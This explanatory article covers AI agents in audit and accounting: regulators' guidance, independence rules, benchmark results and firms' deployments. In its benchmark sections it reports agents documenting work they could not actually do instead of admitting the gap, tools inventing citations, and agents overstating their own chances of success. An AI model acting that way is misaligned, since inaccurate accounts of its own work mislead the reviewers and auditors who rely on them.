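The FRC suggests that firms may also need to recertify a tool when an update changes how it performs, when problems appear, when the standards change, or after enough time has passed. Firms usually get their language models from outside suppliers, which may not disclose the training data or explain how the models work. The FRC does not rule out such models, but a firm may have to test them more. It also advises firms to control whether and when updates reach their audit tools.

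### When a tool that makes mistakes can still be acceptable

No amount of testing will make a language model perfect, so firms have to decide how many mistakes to accept. The FRC starts from audit risk, the chance that auditors approve accounts containing a serious error. A firm may accept more mistakes from an AI-based test that would, when it works properly, reduce this risk much more than the alternatives, as long as the expected audit risk is still lower with the mistakes included.

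Auditors often express this as a simple formula:

audit risk = chance that the accounts contain a serious error × chance that the audit misses it

The FRC gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the pump maker recorded 400 sales in late December and put eight of them in the wrong year. Together, the eight errors are large enough to mislead investors. If the audit team finds one, it will look further and find the rest.

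If a junior picks 40 of the 400 at random and checks them without a mistake, there is still a 43% chance that none of the eight is among them.

An agent checks all 400 sales but overlooks one misdated sale in five. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of missing all eight misdated sales would be about one in 400,000. That estimate is far too low, because an agent's mistakes often share a cause. For example, if its designers let it ignore gaps of up to a week between the invoice and the shipment, it may miss all eight. If it has a blind spot like this at one client in ten, the chance of missing the whole group is about 10%.

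The table also assumes that 5% of similar clients have an error of this kind.

| Test | Chance that the audit misses the error | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Junior checks 40 sales perfectly | 43% | 2.1% |
| Agent checks all 400, with a blind spot at one client in ten | 10% | 0.5% |
| Same agent, but reviewers wrongly dismiss its warnings at one client in five | 28% | 1.4% |
| Agent checks all 400, with a blind spot at half of all clients | 50% | 2.5% |

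The agent is always worse than the junior at checking an individual sale, but it makes the audit safer in two of the three cases. A real team would focus its sample on the riskiest sales and run other tests, so the agent's advantage would usually be smaller.

To use this argument with real numbers, a firm would have to measure how often the agent misses errors and whether the misses cluster at the same clients. It could test this by planting known errors in copies of old audit files. It would also need to know how often reviewers dismiss a correct warning and how many false warnings they have to work through. If the agent wrongly flagged 5% of the good sales, the reviewer would have about 20 false warnings to clear at this client alone.

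The firm would need the same figures for the manual test, which may be the hardest part. Running the agent and the manual test side by side shows where they disagree, but it won't reveal an error both missed. Planting errors would help here too, though auditors who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

The FRC expects much of this to remain a matter of judgement. In its contract example, the firm decides how much assurance it needs about revenue and from that works out how good the tool has to be. It compares the tool with other ways of choosing risky items and then sets the threshold score at which a contract goes to an auditor. A lower threshold makes the tool less likely to leave out a risky contract but gives the auditors more contracts to test.

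### What the largest UK firms were checking in 2024

The six largest UK firms lacked most of these measurements at the time of the FRC's 2025 review, since none formally monitored how its tools affected audit quality. Before approving a tool, they tested whether it worked as intended and gave reliable results. But the audit-risk argument also depends on what auditors do with the output, which those tests don't cover.

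The FRC found that most of the firms had well-established ways of certifying tools, with some gaps:

- Some firms had no documented policy for certification, and some older tools had never been through the formal process.
- Most applied the same process to every centrally approved tool, however risky it was. Some exempted tools that only a few teams used.
- Only two recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions in the certification form. Others said they put them in training and guidance.
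- Firms usually recertified a tool only after a change, and relied on its owner to notice that one was needed. One firm also recertified every tool at least once every three years.
- Firms generally did not monitor whether teams used only approved tools. They tried to prevent the problem by blocking downloads and removing old versions.

The firms told the FRC that their existing checks might not cover the extra risks of AI and that they planned to add more checks. They gave most of these answers in 2024, before EY or KPMG had announced any audit agents, so the gaps may have closed since. The FRC encouraged the firms to develop measures of how tools affect audit quality, but did not require any particular measure.

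The quality of these internal checks now matters more. In March 2026, a week before it issued the AI guidance, the FRC announced that it would carry out fewer formal inspections and rely more on firms' own quality systems, Board Agenda reported. Inspectors may notice something an agent has missed, so with fewer inspections, firms have to find more of their agents' mistakes themselves.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake?

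The FRC's Mark Babington said audit partners are accountable, not the AI's developers. "You can't blame it on the box," he said in Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*.

A partner can't personally test a language model. A central team usually chooses the tool, tests it and decides how many errors are acceptable. If an agent fails because the firm tested it badly, the firm may be more at fault than the partner, but the partner still has to answer for the audit.

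In a dispute, both would need records of what they did. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects auditors to have to show that they took reasonable care in choosing, testing and monitoring the technology. It lists failing to follow up anomalies that the AI found among the likely grounds for a claim. An agent that finds more anomalies than the team follows up can therefore increase the firm's legal exposure. If it flags 500 expenses and the team looks into only 50, the file will show 450 warnings that nobody followed up.

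*AI in Audit* (June 2025), the FRC's first guidance on the subject, says that auditors must document AI tools in the audit file under the existing documentation standard. In the contract example, the file records why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected, what risks it found in them and how the auditors tested them. The firm keeps the rest of the paperwork centrally.

### The US relies on general standards

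The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has not issued a standard specifically on AI. Its general standards still apply, including those on audit evidence (AS 1105), supervision (AS 1201), documentation (AS 1215) and how auditors respond to risks (AS 2301). An amended version of QC 1000, its standard on firms' quality control, takes effect on 15 December 2026.

The PCAOB amended its rules in 2024 to cover audit tests that use software to analyse data. MindBridge, which sells audit software, told the board in 2026 that the changes left important questions open. If a tool gives every transaction a risk score and auditors investigate only the high ones, it is unclear whether the low scores count as evidence that the other transactions are sound. MindBridge has a commercial interest in the answer, but the problem is real, because the answer determines whether the auditors have tested every transaction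 or only used the tool to help choose a sample.

The FRC deals with the same issue in its contract example. The evidence comes mainly from the auditors' tests of the high-risk contracts, together with any other procedures, and the auditors use the scores to decide where to look. This cautious approach gives the firm less credit for the agent's work on the remaining contracts.

A working group told the PCAOB's board in May 2024 to issue guidance and try out new technology, but the PCAOB did not release the group's report until September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025). In December 2025, the acting chair, George Botic, said AI could reduce the risk of missing irregularities but might also "erode qualities that go to the core" of being an effective auditor, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic flags opportunities and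 risks in AI* (2025).

The US audit board, the PCAOB, got new leaders in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported that in May they dropped almost all of the previous rule-writing projects, keeping only research on technology. The new chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood's *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026).

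The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* sets out the board's current plans. Staff are studying how auditors and companies use new technology and how it may affect audit quality. This could lead to new standards, guidance or more research. Staff also plan guidance on what the PCAOB calls "super intelligence", which seems to mean AI in general. It would cover how auditors use the technology and how they should audit companies that use it in their accounts. The PCAOB has given no publication date.

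Many audits of private American companies follow standards from a different body, the American Institute of CPAs. Its standards board is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

### Independence, and who can work with which AI company

Auditors must be independent of the companies they audit, and must look independent to a reasonable outsider, because an audit opinion is worth little if the auditor has a reason to please the client. AI makes this harder because an agent that reads all of a client's data will find things the client would like to know.

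In November 2026 the FRC published guidance on sharing AI-derived findings, after auditors asked for help. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) describes the four threats to independence that the guidance covers. An auditor may effectively help run the company (the management threat), check its own work (self-review), have its own interests at stake (self-interest) or become too close to the client's managers (familiarity). The guidance explains existing rules and adds no new ones.

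Suppose the auditor's agent finds that one of the pump maker's warehouses often ships goods after the sales team has recorded the sale. The auditor can report this because it affects the accounts. If the agent also suggests cheaper delivery routes, that advice is unrelated to the audit and may look like a demonstration to win consulting work. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the FRC considers the risk greater when the work behind a finding is not part of the audit.

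The guidance also covers clients who use the auditor's technology. If the pump maker let the auditor's agent approve or block its sales entries, the auditor could be doing management's job. Under the FRC's Ethical Standard, management's responsibilities include authorising transactions and designing internal controls.

Building AI tools can create a self-review threat too. According to ACCA, UK accountancy bodies named this risk in a draft ethics statement in June 2026, citing a firm that uses an AI system it helped design. Read literally, that example could cover much of the Big Four's own audit software. The threat is clearer when the client uses the system. If PwC built the pump maker an agent that drafts its accounting entries, PwC could hardly give an independent opinion on them.

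Independence rules also restrict which AI companies a firm can work with, though the November guidance doesn't deal with alliances. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 2-01 bars auditors from direct business relationships with companies they audit, and from indirect ones that are material. An auditor can still buy those companies' products as an ordinary customer. A firm can use the AI model of a software company it audits, but developing and selling a product with that company would be a problem.

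The firms' alliances fit this rule. According to the technology companies' annual filings, Deloitte audits Microsoft, EY audits Alphabet and Amazon, and PwC audits Nvidia. EY built its agent platform with Nvidia and works closely with Microsoft, neither of which it audits. PwC has agreements with Google and Amazon, and KPMG has agreements with Google and Microsoft. The firms may have had other reasons for these choices, and the rule leaves each of them several suppliers to choose from.

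The same rule can limit an AI company's choice of auditor. Deloitte, KPMG and PwC all have deals with Anthropic, and PwC has also been helping Anthropic with its payroll and financial controls. PwC could not independently audit controls it had recently helped to set up, and the other two might have to change their alliances before taking on the audit. The rule's details may change, because the PCAOB is reviewing its independence rules and staff expect to give the board a proposal in early 2027.

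### Do unclear rules hold firms back?

Some people in the industry think uncertainty about the rules slows firms down. In remarks published as the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member warned that firms might return to less effective manual methods because they know how inspectors will judge those methods. The PCAOB later received 71 letters about its priorities, and clear guidance on using AI in practice was one of the main themes, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*.

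Others think the rules follow what firms already do. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) wrote that guidance had largely trailed innovation. PCAOB board member Christina Ho made a similar point in Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), though she also wanted clearer guidance. The FRC said in March 2026 that it was codifying good practice, not responding to failures it had found. By then KPMG had been adding agents to its audit platform for almost a year.

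The dates suggest that unclear rules did not stop the Big Four from using agents on audits. The board member's warning was a prediction, and the letters describe what people wanted from the PCAOB but don't identify any projects they had abandoned.

Uncertainty could still affect how much firms rely on agents. If a firm doesn't know whether an inspector will accept an agent's test, it can run the agent and repeat the work by hand. It can then say it uses agents in its audits, but it pays for both tests and saves little or no time. The firm would stay at the third level of deployment, using agents inside client work without relying on their results. Researchers could check this by comparing how often audit teams repeat an agent's work in the UK, which has guidance, and in the US, which is still preparing it, but firms would have to publish those figures.

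Smaller firms may have more to gain from clear rules, because they have fewer specialists to interpret general standards. But the FRC's *Research* page on audit technology says they may also lack the money and technical knowledge to install and adapt the tools, which guidance alone won't fix. ICAEW's *Last chance for audit firms to join FRC’s tech and AI sandbox* (2026) reports that the FRC has set up a "sandbox" where firms of any size can get support with AI and other audit technology. In the US, the PCAOB created a consultation process in June to give firms quicker and more consistent answers, according to Hagy's *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process* (2026). A firm unsure how the standards apply to an agent could ask through this process before using the agent on a client's audit.

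## How well agents do audit work when tested

The FRC will accept an audit tool that makes some mistakes, so a firm has to know how many its agents make. EY and PwC have described how they test their audit agents but have given no error rates. The most detailed public figures come from an experiment with general AI models on invented audits. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the work of a junior auditor and graded the results. Seven of the eight researchers had worked at Modus Audit, which has a commercial interest in audit agents.

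### Ninety tasks at six invented companies

Real audit files are confidential, so the researchers invented six companies in manufacturing and staffing services. A program chose each company's basic facts, such as its yearly revenue and the share it spends on pay. It then calculated the other records from these so that amounts and dates would agree across documents. Some of the starting values came from statistics on past audits, with random noise added to hide any single audit's contribution. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours helping to build and check the material.

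Each company has 179 files on average, including invoices, ledgers, bank confirmations and an audit plan. It also has seven or eight blank workpapers, each for one area such as cash, debt or revenue. The agent receives the files and one workpaper that lists the procedures to perform. For revenue, it may have to trace recorded sales to orders, invoices and shipping records, as the junior did at the pump maker. In 45 tasks the agent completes a blank workpaper, and in another 45 it corrects one that a model has already filled in.

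Each workpaper has about ten scored checks on entries that auditors considered vital, and it passes only if it meets every check that applies. The checks cover a sample of the contents, much as a manager's review would, so a workpaper that passes may still contain a mistake elsewhere.

### Right most of the time, but not every time

Each model completed all 45 workpapers eight times. The table shows six of the eleven models.

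| Model | Workpapers passed | Checks met | Tasks passed in all eight runs | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 96% | 44% | $3.30 | 11 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 95% | 31% | $6.49 | 13 min |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 91% | 18% | $1.62 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 91% | 13% | $2.96 | 8 min |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 86% | 0% | $0.63 | 9 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 88% | 18% | $1.80 | 19 min |

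Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.84% of the checks but passed only 69.17% of the workpapers, because missing one check fails the whole workpaper. A model with a 95.84% chance of meeting each of ten independent checks would meet all ten about 65% of the time, close to the actual result.

Opus 5.5's failures were concentrated in some tasks. Over eight runs, it passed 20 of the 45 tasks every time (44.44%), failed six every time, and passed the other 19 in about 59% of its runs. If it had the same 69% chance of passing every task and each run was independent, it would be expected to pass only two or three tasks (about 5%) all eight times, and it would almost never fail six tasks every time.

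The failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed almost the same share of workpapers overall, but Gemini passed 18% of the tasks every time, while Kimi passed none of them every time. Gemini would be easier to use, because a firm that could identify its reliable tasks could give it those and keep the rest for people.

At least one model can score higher than this when it reasons for longer before answering. The researchers ran nearly all the models at a medium reasoning setting. When they raised GPT-6 Astra to its maximum, the share of workpapers it passed rose from 43.61% to 71.11%, the time it took rose from eight minutes to 25, and the cost rose from $2.96 to $8.27. They did not try the maximum setting on Opus 5.5.

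### Can a firm tell which workpapers are safe?

The agents' performance varied with the area of the audit. The pass rates below are averages for all eleven models, and the last two columns compare the agents' speed with the researchers' estimates for auditors working by hand.

| Workpaper | Passed | Auditor's estimated time | Typical agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 95% | 2–4 hours | 7 min |
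| Accounts payable | 68% | 4–6 hours | 9 min |
| Cash | 56% | 3–5 hours | 8 min |
| Fixed assets | 54% | 2–4 hours | 8 min |
| Debt | 52% | 3–5 hours | 8 min |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 17% | 6–10 hours | 12 min |
| Revenue | 8% | 8–12 hours | 10 min |
| Accounts receivable | 4% | 6–10 hours | 12 min |

Opus 5.5 met every scored check in every run on accounts payable and on journal-entry completeness, which tests whether the client has handed over all its journal entries. It met only 88% of the checks on revenue and 89% on accounts receivable (money that customers owe). The pump maker's misdated sale falls under revenue, one of the areas where agents are least reliable.

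A firm could reasonably start with the first two areas, but a perfect score at six companies is limited evidence of how well an agent will do at the next client. An agent with a weakness that shows up at one company in three would still get through six companies without a mistake about 9% of the time. The six companies also came from the same program, so they are probably more alike than a firm's real clients.

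Asking an agent how confident it is may not reveal much about whether its work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. The estimates were most realistic when agents were told to look for bugs in the work, so a firm that asks for an estimate should also ask the agent to look for problems.

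A firm could also run the same agent on a task several times and compare the results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for whether an agent repeatedly succeeds or repeatedly fails at the same task. If two runs give different answers, a person should look at both. This could help with the 19 tasks that Opus 5.5 sometimes passed, but it may miss the six that it always failed, since the runs could all give the same wrong answer. Opus 5.5 passed 87% of tasks at least once in eight tries, but the firm would need someone who could recognise the right answer to benefit from that.

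### Four common mistakes

When auditors compared the agents' workpapers with the reference versions, they found four kinds of mistake again and again.

Some agents stopped searching too early. In one case, an agent opened a schedule of shipments around the year end that lacked the necessary detail and concluded that the detail was unavailable, although it was in the full shipping log. At the pump maker, an agent that stopped at the schedule would never find out that the goods left on 3 January.

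Agents also accepted weak evidence. One checked the amounts customers owed against the client's own report of cash receipts, when it should have used the bank statement. A payment the client had invented could appear in both the ledger and the report, so a match between them would prove little.

A third problem was that agents tended not to leave anything unfinished. One procedure required checking events after the year end, but the files contained no information from that period. The agent tested and documented transactions from the year itself instead of writing that it couldn't do the procedure. Deloitte's tools in Australia probably did something similar when they filled gaps in citations with invented books.

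In the last kind of mistake, an agent changed one part of a workpaper without checking how that affected the rest. For example, one agent added figures to a table, so the column total included amounts that did not belong in it.

A reviewer may notice a wrong total because it doesn't match another document. The other three mistakes are harder to see because the workpaper looks complete and may cite real files. To catch them, the reviewer has to know what evidence the agent should have used, and that takes the experience EY's Jeschonneck said reviewers would need.

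### One agent reviewing another's work

EY plans an agent that reviews auditors' workpapers, and the FRC lists a second model as one possible safeguard. The 45 review tasks test a simple version of this idea. For each task, Huang and colleagues took a workpaper completed by a randomly chosen model and gave it to the same ten models to check and correct.

Before the review, 13 of the 45 workpapers (28.89%) passed. After Opus 5.5 corrected them, 28 (62.22%) did. All ten models improved the average, but GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each raised the number that passed only to 15. Some workpapers got worse, so a reviewing agent can also introduce errors.

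Even with the best reviewer, 17 of the 45 workpapers still failed. Opus 5.5 did slightly better when it completed the workpapers from scratch, but the difference may be chance because the models ran each review task only once. An agent's review seems useful as an extra step before a person looks at the work, but it would be a poor replacement for that person.

### Minutes instead of hours

The agents' typical times ranged from seven to twelve minutes across the eight areas, compared with an estimated two to twelve hours for an auditor. Opus 5.5 cost $3.30 per workpaper on average, so even running it eight times on each one would cost a firm about $26.

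But agents do worst in the areas where they could save the most time. By the estimates in the table, an auditor would need 34 to 56 hours to complete one workpaper from each of the eight areas. Revenue, receivables and journal-entry risk testing account for 20 to 32 of those hours, nearly three-fifths of the total. A firm that used agents only where they passed most of the time would still have people doing the slowest work.

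The estimates also leave out senior review and any corrections that follow, for both people and agents. Agents can make the review slower. They tended to write too much about how they reached an answer and too little about what the evidence showed, often in sentence fragments and badly formatted cells. If a manager needed one hour to review a junior's revenue workpaper but four to check an agent's, the firm would save several hours of the junior's time but use three more of the manager's, which cost more and are harder to find.

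An agent's speed also depends on how it operates the software. In most of the experiment, agents worked with the files directly through typed commands. In one test, ChatGPT instead completed the eight workpapers for one company through the screen, mainly with a mouse and keyboard. It passed four of the eight, about the same share as GPT-6 Astra achieved with commands, but took 283 minutes instead of 65. An agent built into an audit platform, like EY's, should avoid most of that delay.

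### An unusually tidy client

The experiment covers one stage of an audit. Before the agents started, someone had already assessed the risks, chosen the procedures and designed the workpapers. The agents also did not have to question a finance director whose explanation made no sense.

The test clients were also easier to deal with than most real ones. Their files contained some flaws, but the researchers did not score the parts of a workpaper that those flaws affected. Real clients send the wrong document, forget much of what the auditor requested and answer questions weeks later. The agents could not ask for anything more, which sometimes made their work harder, but they also never had to recognize a polite but evasive reply.

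However, the researchers tested general models with simple tools. An audit firm's agents may do better because the firm can add its own instructions, checks and software. Huang and colleagues believe that results on their test correlate with performance on real audits, but they did not compare the two.

The most important missing figure is the human error rate. Auditors completed too few workpapers for the researchers to calculate one, and their levels of experience varied. We therefore don't know whether a junior would get 95% of these workpapers right on the first try or only 60%. Without that rate, we can't tell from the experiment whether using an agent makes an audit more or less safe, but we can see where the agents make mistakes and how much checking they need.

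### Bookkeeping is harder without instructions

Agents did much worse in a test of bookkeeping. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks that accountants do when they close a company's books at the end of a month. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in July, meeting 56.4% of the scoring criteria, but it fully completed just 9.5% of tasks on a single try. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 2.6% of tasks correctly in all eight runs. For 58% of the tasks, no model ever produced a full solution.

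Part of the gap is deliberate, because the researchers began with 599 possible tasks and kept the companies on which three leading models had scored worst. The agents also got a short request without a list of files or a method, whereas the audit workpapers set out each procedure. This difference in instructions may be one reason to prefer narrow agents such as KPMG's, though the two tests differ in too many ways to prove it.

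The models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. Of 74 failures by the three best models, 53 were mainly reasoning errors and none came from misusing a tool. In one failure, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the organisation was not yet free to use. An auditor would have to catch that kind of error in a client's books, but an audit agent with the same weakness might accept it.

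Specialised software did not help much. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that a set-up modelled on one at Ramp, a company that makes accounting software, raised scores by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The set-up lacked the accounting skills, memory and controls of Ramp's full product, so the result is only weak evidence against the platforms that the Big Four are building.

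Newer models score higher. By November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. None of the three was tested on the audit workpapers. Their scores also can't be compared directly with the earlier 56.4%, because Mercor, which runs the test, has since changed it. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the test now has 100 tasks, averages four runs instead of three and penalises models that hedge between several answers. Mercor says the best models still complete only a small share of tasks fully on the first try.

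### Fraud that a passage does not mention

An auditor also has to consider whether the client is lying. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three ways, using 84 enforcement cases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the results were very different.

First, the models received a company's original figures, its corrected figures and management's explanation of its performance. Several models, including GPT-5.5, correctly rejected the explanation in all 34 cases. But every explanation was misleading, so a program that rejected everything would also score 100%. Some correct answers were poorly reasoned. For example, MQ Associates had reported a profit of $1.2 million instead of a loss of $3.7 million by setting aside too little for bills it would not collect in full. GPT-5.5 rejected management's explanation because the explanation discussed the wrong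 years, and did not identify the accounting trick.

In the second test, the models saw only a passage from a company's report and had to say whether it was misleading. All 294 passages were misleading, but GPT-5.5 flagged only 4.1%, and the best model, a version of Qwen3, flagged 24.5%. These scores understate the models' ability. One passage, from the Tribune Company, reported that revenue had risen by 2% and gave ordinary reasons. It left out that the company had inflated its newspapers' circulation, which nobody could have discovered from the passage alone.

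In the third test, the models read a description of the misconduct and sorted it into one of five types. GPT-5.5 did best, at 52.2%. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 37%.

The first two tests contain no honest companies, so they don't show how often a model would wrongly flag one. Auditors need to know that, since a tool that flags every client is no more useful than one that flags none. In the first test the models also had the corrected figures, which auditors don't have while a fraud is going on. The results do suggest that a model will usually accept a company's own account of itself. An agent that looks for fraud would need evidence from outside the company and a person prepared to doubt both the company and the agent.

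### Which uses the results support

Good evidence supports having agents draft workpapers that an experienced person then checks against the sources. This is the third level of deployment, where agents are used in client work. The agents are fast and cheap enough that a firm could afford a careful review, which should be most thorough for revenue and receivables.

A firm could also begin to test whether it can rely on an agent for a few mechanical jobs, such as checking that a list of journal entries is complete. It would first need to run its own trials on many more clients, and to repeat them whenever it changed the model or its settings, since the reasoning setting alone made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's results.

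The results do not support letting an agent finish a batch of sales while the reviewer opens only the exceptions, or replacing the human reviewer with a second agent. In the pump maker's case, opening only the exceptions would mean trusting the 37 sales marked as clean, in the area where the average model passed 8% of workpapers.

These tests provide no evidence for or against some of the Big Four's more ambitious plans. PwC's Australian agents help assess risks and plan the audit, but people had already done both in the workpaper experiment. KPMG's newest agents direct other agents, a setup Huang and colleagues did not test. None of the three tests covers tax, although EY introduced agents there first and KPMG chose to start there with Claude.

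## Newer adopters outside the Big Four

Accounting firms outside the Big Four are also adopting AI agents. These firms range from networks with thousands of staff to practices with six, and they use agents for very different work, although people often describe them as the early adopters and the Big Four as the cautious ones. Some are buying audit platforms, some have investors who pay for the technology, and in some a bookkeeper has installed an agent on an office laptop.

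### Grant Thornton begins with private companies

Grant Thornton, a mid-sized network, has launched an audit platform called gtap in the US. The network's Irish firm built the first version for the Irish market. The platform takes financial data from a client's systems, standardizes it and produces workpapers. A spokesperson said in Accounting Today's *Grant Thornton launches AI-enabled audit platform* that auditors used to pull data from one system, reformat it in another and build the workpapers by hand.

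Much of this is ordinary automation, such as converting every client's ledger to the same layout, which requires no decisions. The agents are mostly still to come. The spokesperson said they "will be able to" handle routine audit tasks and spot unusual activity on their own, so the launch is weaker evidence of agents in client work than KPMG's expense agent, which was already running tests in 2025.

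In its launch announcement, Grant Thornton said that its professionals supervise every step. It also said that gtap makes audits more consistent and reduces errors, but gave no figures.

The firm chose to use gtap on private companies first and add public companies the following year. The platform and the firm are the same in both cases, so the order suggests that the type of client affects how fast a firm adopts the technology. The PCAOB inspects public-company audits, and outside investors may sue over them. But private companies may also have simpler accounts, which would make them a sensible place to start.

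Grant Thornton has gone further with agents outside financial audits. Microsoft's *How Grant Thornton is building an AI‑powered professional services firm* (2026) describes custom agents that support research, proposals and tests of internal controls. The firm tries new tools on its own work before offering similar ones to clients. Microsoft supplies much of the technology and published no results. O'Bannon's *Grant Thornton Advisors Partners with Fieldguide for Agentic AI* (2026) reported in July that the US advisory business would base its risk and controls tool on agents from Fieldguide, a software company.

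Other mid-sized firms have followed a similar order. BDO also works with Fieldguide, in risk advisory. In January, RSM (2026) gave its more than 4,000 US assurance staff Ask Luca, an assistant that answers questions from the firm's audit manuals, and called it a foundation for future agents. By June, RSM (2026) had agents automating routine steps in myRSM, a platform for all three service lines. Jessie Kanter, a partner at Citrin Cooperman in New York, was still preparing for audit agents when the Journal of Accountancy interviewed her for *How AI is transforming the audit and what it means for CPAs*.

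### 7,000 tax returns at Crete

Crete Professionals Alliance is a group of almost 30 US accounting firms with more than 2,000 staff and over $500 million in yearly revenue. It changed its name to Current in June 2026, according to CMOtech's *Current rebrands to push AI-led tax work in accounting* (2026). The local firms keep their own names, leaders and equity. Thrive Holdings, an investment company that buys and runs businesses, is an owner of the group and supplies it with engineers.

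Those engineers spent six months with OpenAI building Tax AI, an agent that prepares tax returns for individuals, estates and trusts. An accountant uploads the client's documents and any notes. Tax AI sorts the documents, extracts each figure with a reference to its source, and enters the figures in the firm's tax software. The accountant then corrects the figures, reviews the return and approves it for filing.

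These corrections also help improve the agent. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who rents out a house and sends handwritten notes, emails and a spreadsheet. The tax return must include the number of days the house was let at a fair rent. If accountants repeatedly have to fill in that number, the system groups their corrections and turns them into a test. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, looks for the cause, changes the code and reruns the test, along with older tests to check that nothing else has broken. A human engineer decides whether to release the change.

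The agent took about six weeks, with a lot of help from engineers, to reach 90% precision and recall on rental properties. Precision is the share of the agent's entries that are right, and recall is the share of the required entries that it finds. The tools built during that work made later tax schedules easier to add.

Tax AI processed 7,000 returns in its first tax season. Srinivasan and colleagues report that it cut preparation time by about a third and raised throughput by about 50%. These are the same result, because a preparer who spends a third less time on each return can finish 50% more of them. They also report "up to 97% accuracy", which is a best case. At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields right. Within six weeks 86% did, which left about one return in seven with more than a quarter of its fields wrong or missing.

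The accuracy figures also depend on the accountants who check the returns. The system compares the agent's draft with the return the accountant filed, so a wrong figure that a hurried accountant overlooks counts as correct. The comparison can also understate the agent's accuracy when an accountant changes an entry out of preference. A second accountant could recheck a random sample of filed returns to show how much either problem matters.

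Everyone who reported these results has an interest in them. Srinivasan and Shamdasani work at Thrive Holdings and their co-authors work at OpenAI, which had taken a stake in Thrive Holdings the December before (OpenAI, 2025). They also mention a senior accountant whose tax preparation time fell from 180 hours to 15, a 92% cut that was far from typical.

Even so, 7,000 returns is a better figure than most the Big Four have published, because it counts real client work. The deployment is at the third level, agents inside client work. It doesn't reach reliance, because an accountant approves every filing.

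Thrive and OpenAI are using the same design for bookkeeping and audit. Audit may be harder because the method relies on people correcting the agent's mistakes. An accountant can often spot a wrong figure on a tax return because it conflicts with a document they know well. But if an audit agent wrongly marks a sale as clean and the reviewer opens only the exceptions, nobody corrects the mistake and the agent can't learn from it.

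### Modus buys into an audit firm

Modus Audit, whose staff helped write FinancialAuditBench, was founded in 2025 to build AI for audits. In April 2026 it announced $85 million in funding led by Lightspeed, a venture capital firm. To create what it calls an "AI-native accounting firm", Modus bought a stake in an existing accounting business that already had clients and auditors. The business is one of the 200 largest in the US, with more than $30 million in revenue.

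Lightspeed's *Building the World's First AI-Native Audit Technology* (2026) explains why a company might own an audit firm rather than sell software to one. Selling software to audit firms is difficult, and Lightspeed believes that engineers can build good audit tools only by working with auditors every day. An owner also shares in the firm's growth instead of just collecting a supplier's fee.

By April, Modus had put seven AI workflows into the firm, each covering one part of an audit from start to finish. Lightspeed did not name the parts or say how much of the agents' work the auditors recheck. Based on their benchmark, Huang and colleagues at Modus expect that auditors will still need to review the agents' work. Modus sells audit agents, so it might have preferred a better result, but a hard test also helps it argue that general models are not enough.

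Lightspeed, an investor in Modus, estimates the savings at "approximately tens of thousands of hours" a year for auditors and clients combined. If the figure were 20,000 hours, it would equal about 11 full-time jobs. Lightspeed warns that it has not independently verified third-party information. Modus also said it expected the firm to more than double its organic growth rate in 2026.

Modus invests in firms with an alternative practice structure, the US accounting term for splitting the business in two. A licensed firm performs the audits and signs the opinions, while a separate company, which outside investors can own, does the tax and advisory work. Grant Thornton's US business has the same structure. Grant Thornton LLP is the licensed audit firm, and the private-equity firm New Mountain Capital has invested in Grant Thornton Advisors. Investors can therefore pay for the agents, though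 the licensed auditors are responsible for the agents' errors.

### Agents that staff install themselves

A small practice can start using AI without an investor or a technology department. Sarah Harris, co-founder of the six-person firm Agate CPA, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *Real-life ways small firms use AI* that small practitioners with little technical background are solving practice problems with free or inexpensive programs.

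OpenClaw and Claude Cowork are two of the best-known general-purpose agents. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own computer. The user sends it instructions through a chat app, and it carries them out across files and other programs. Users can add "skills", which are small packages for particular jobs. Cowork, from Anthropic, runs in a desktop app. The user points it to a folder and gives it a task, such as turning a year of PDF bank statements into a spreadsheet.

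*AI agents shake up accounting firms' bookkeeping workflows* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that both can process large batches of transactions within minutes. OpenClaw has also filled in tax workpapers from long documents. Like a junior accountant's work, the results are good on routine items and weak on unusual ones, so an accountant still has to check them.

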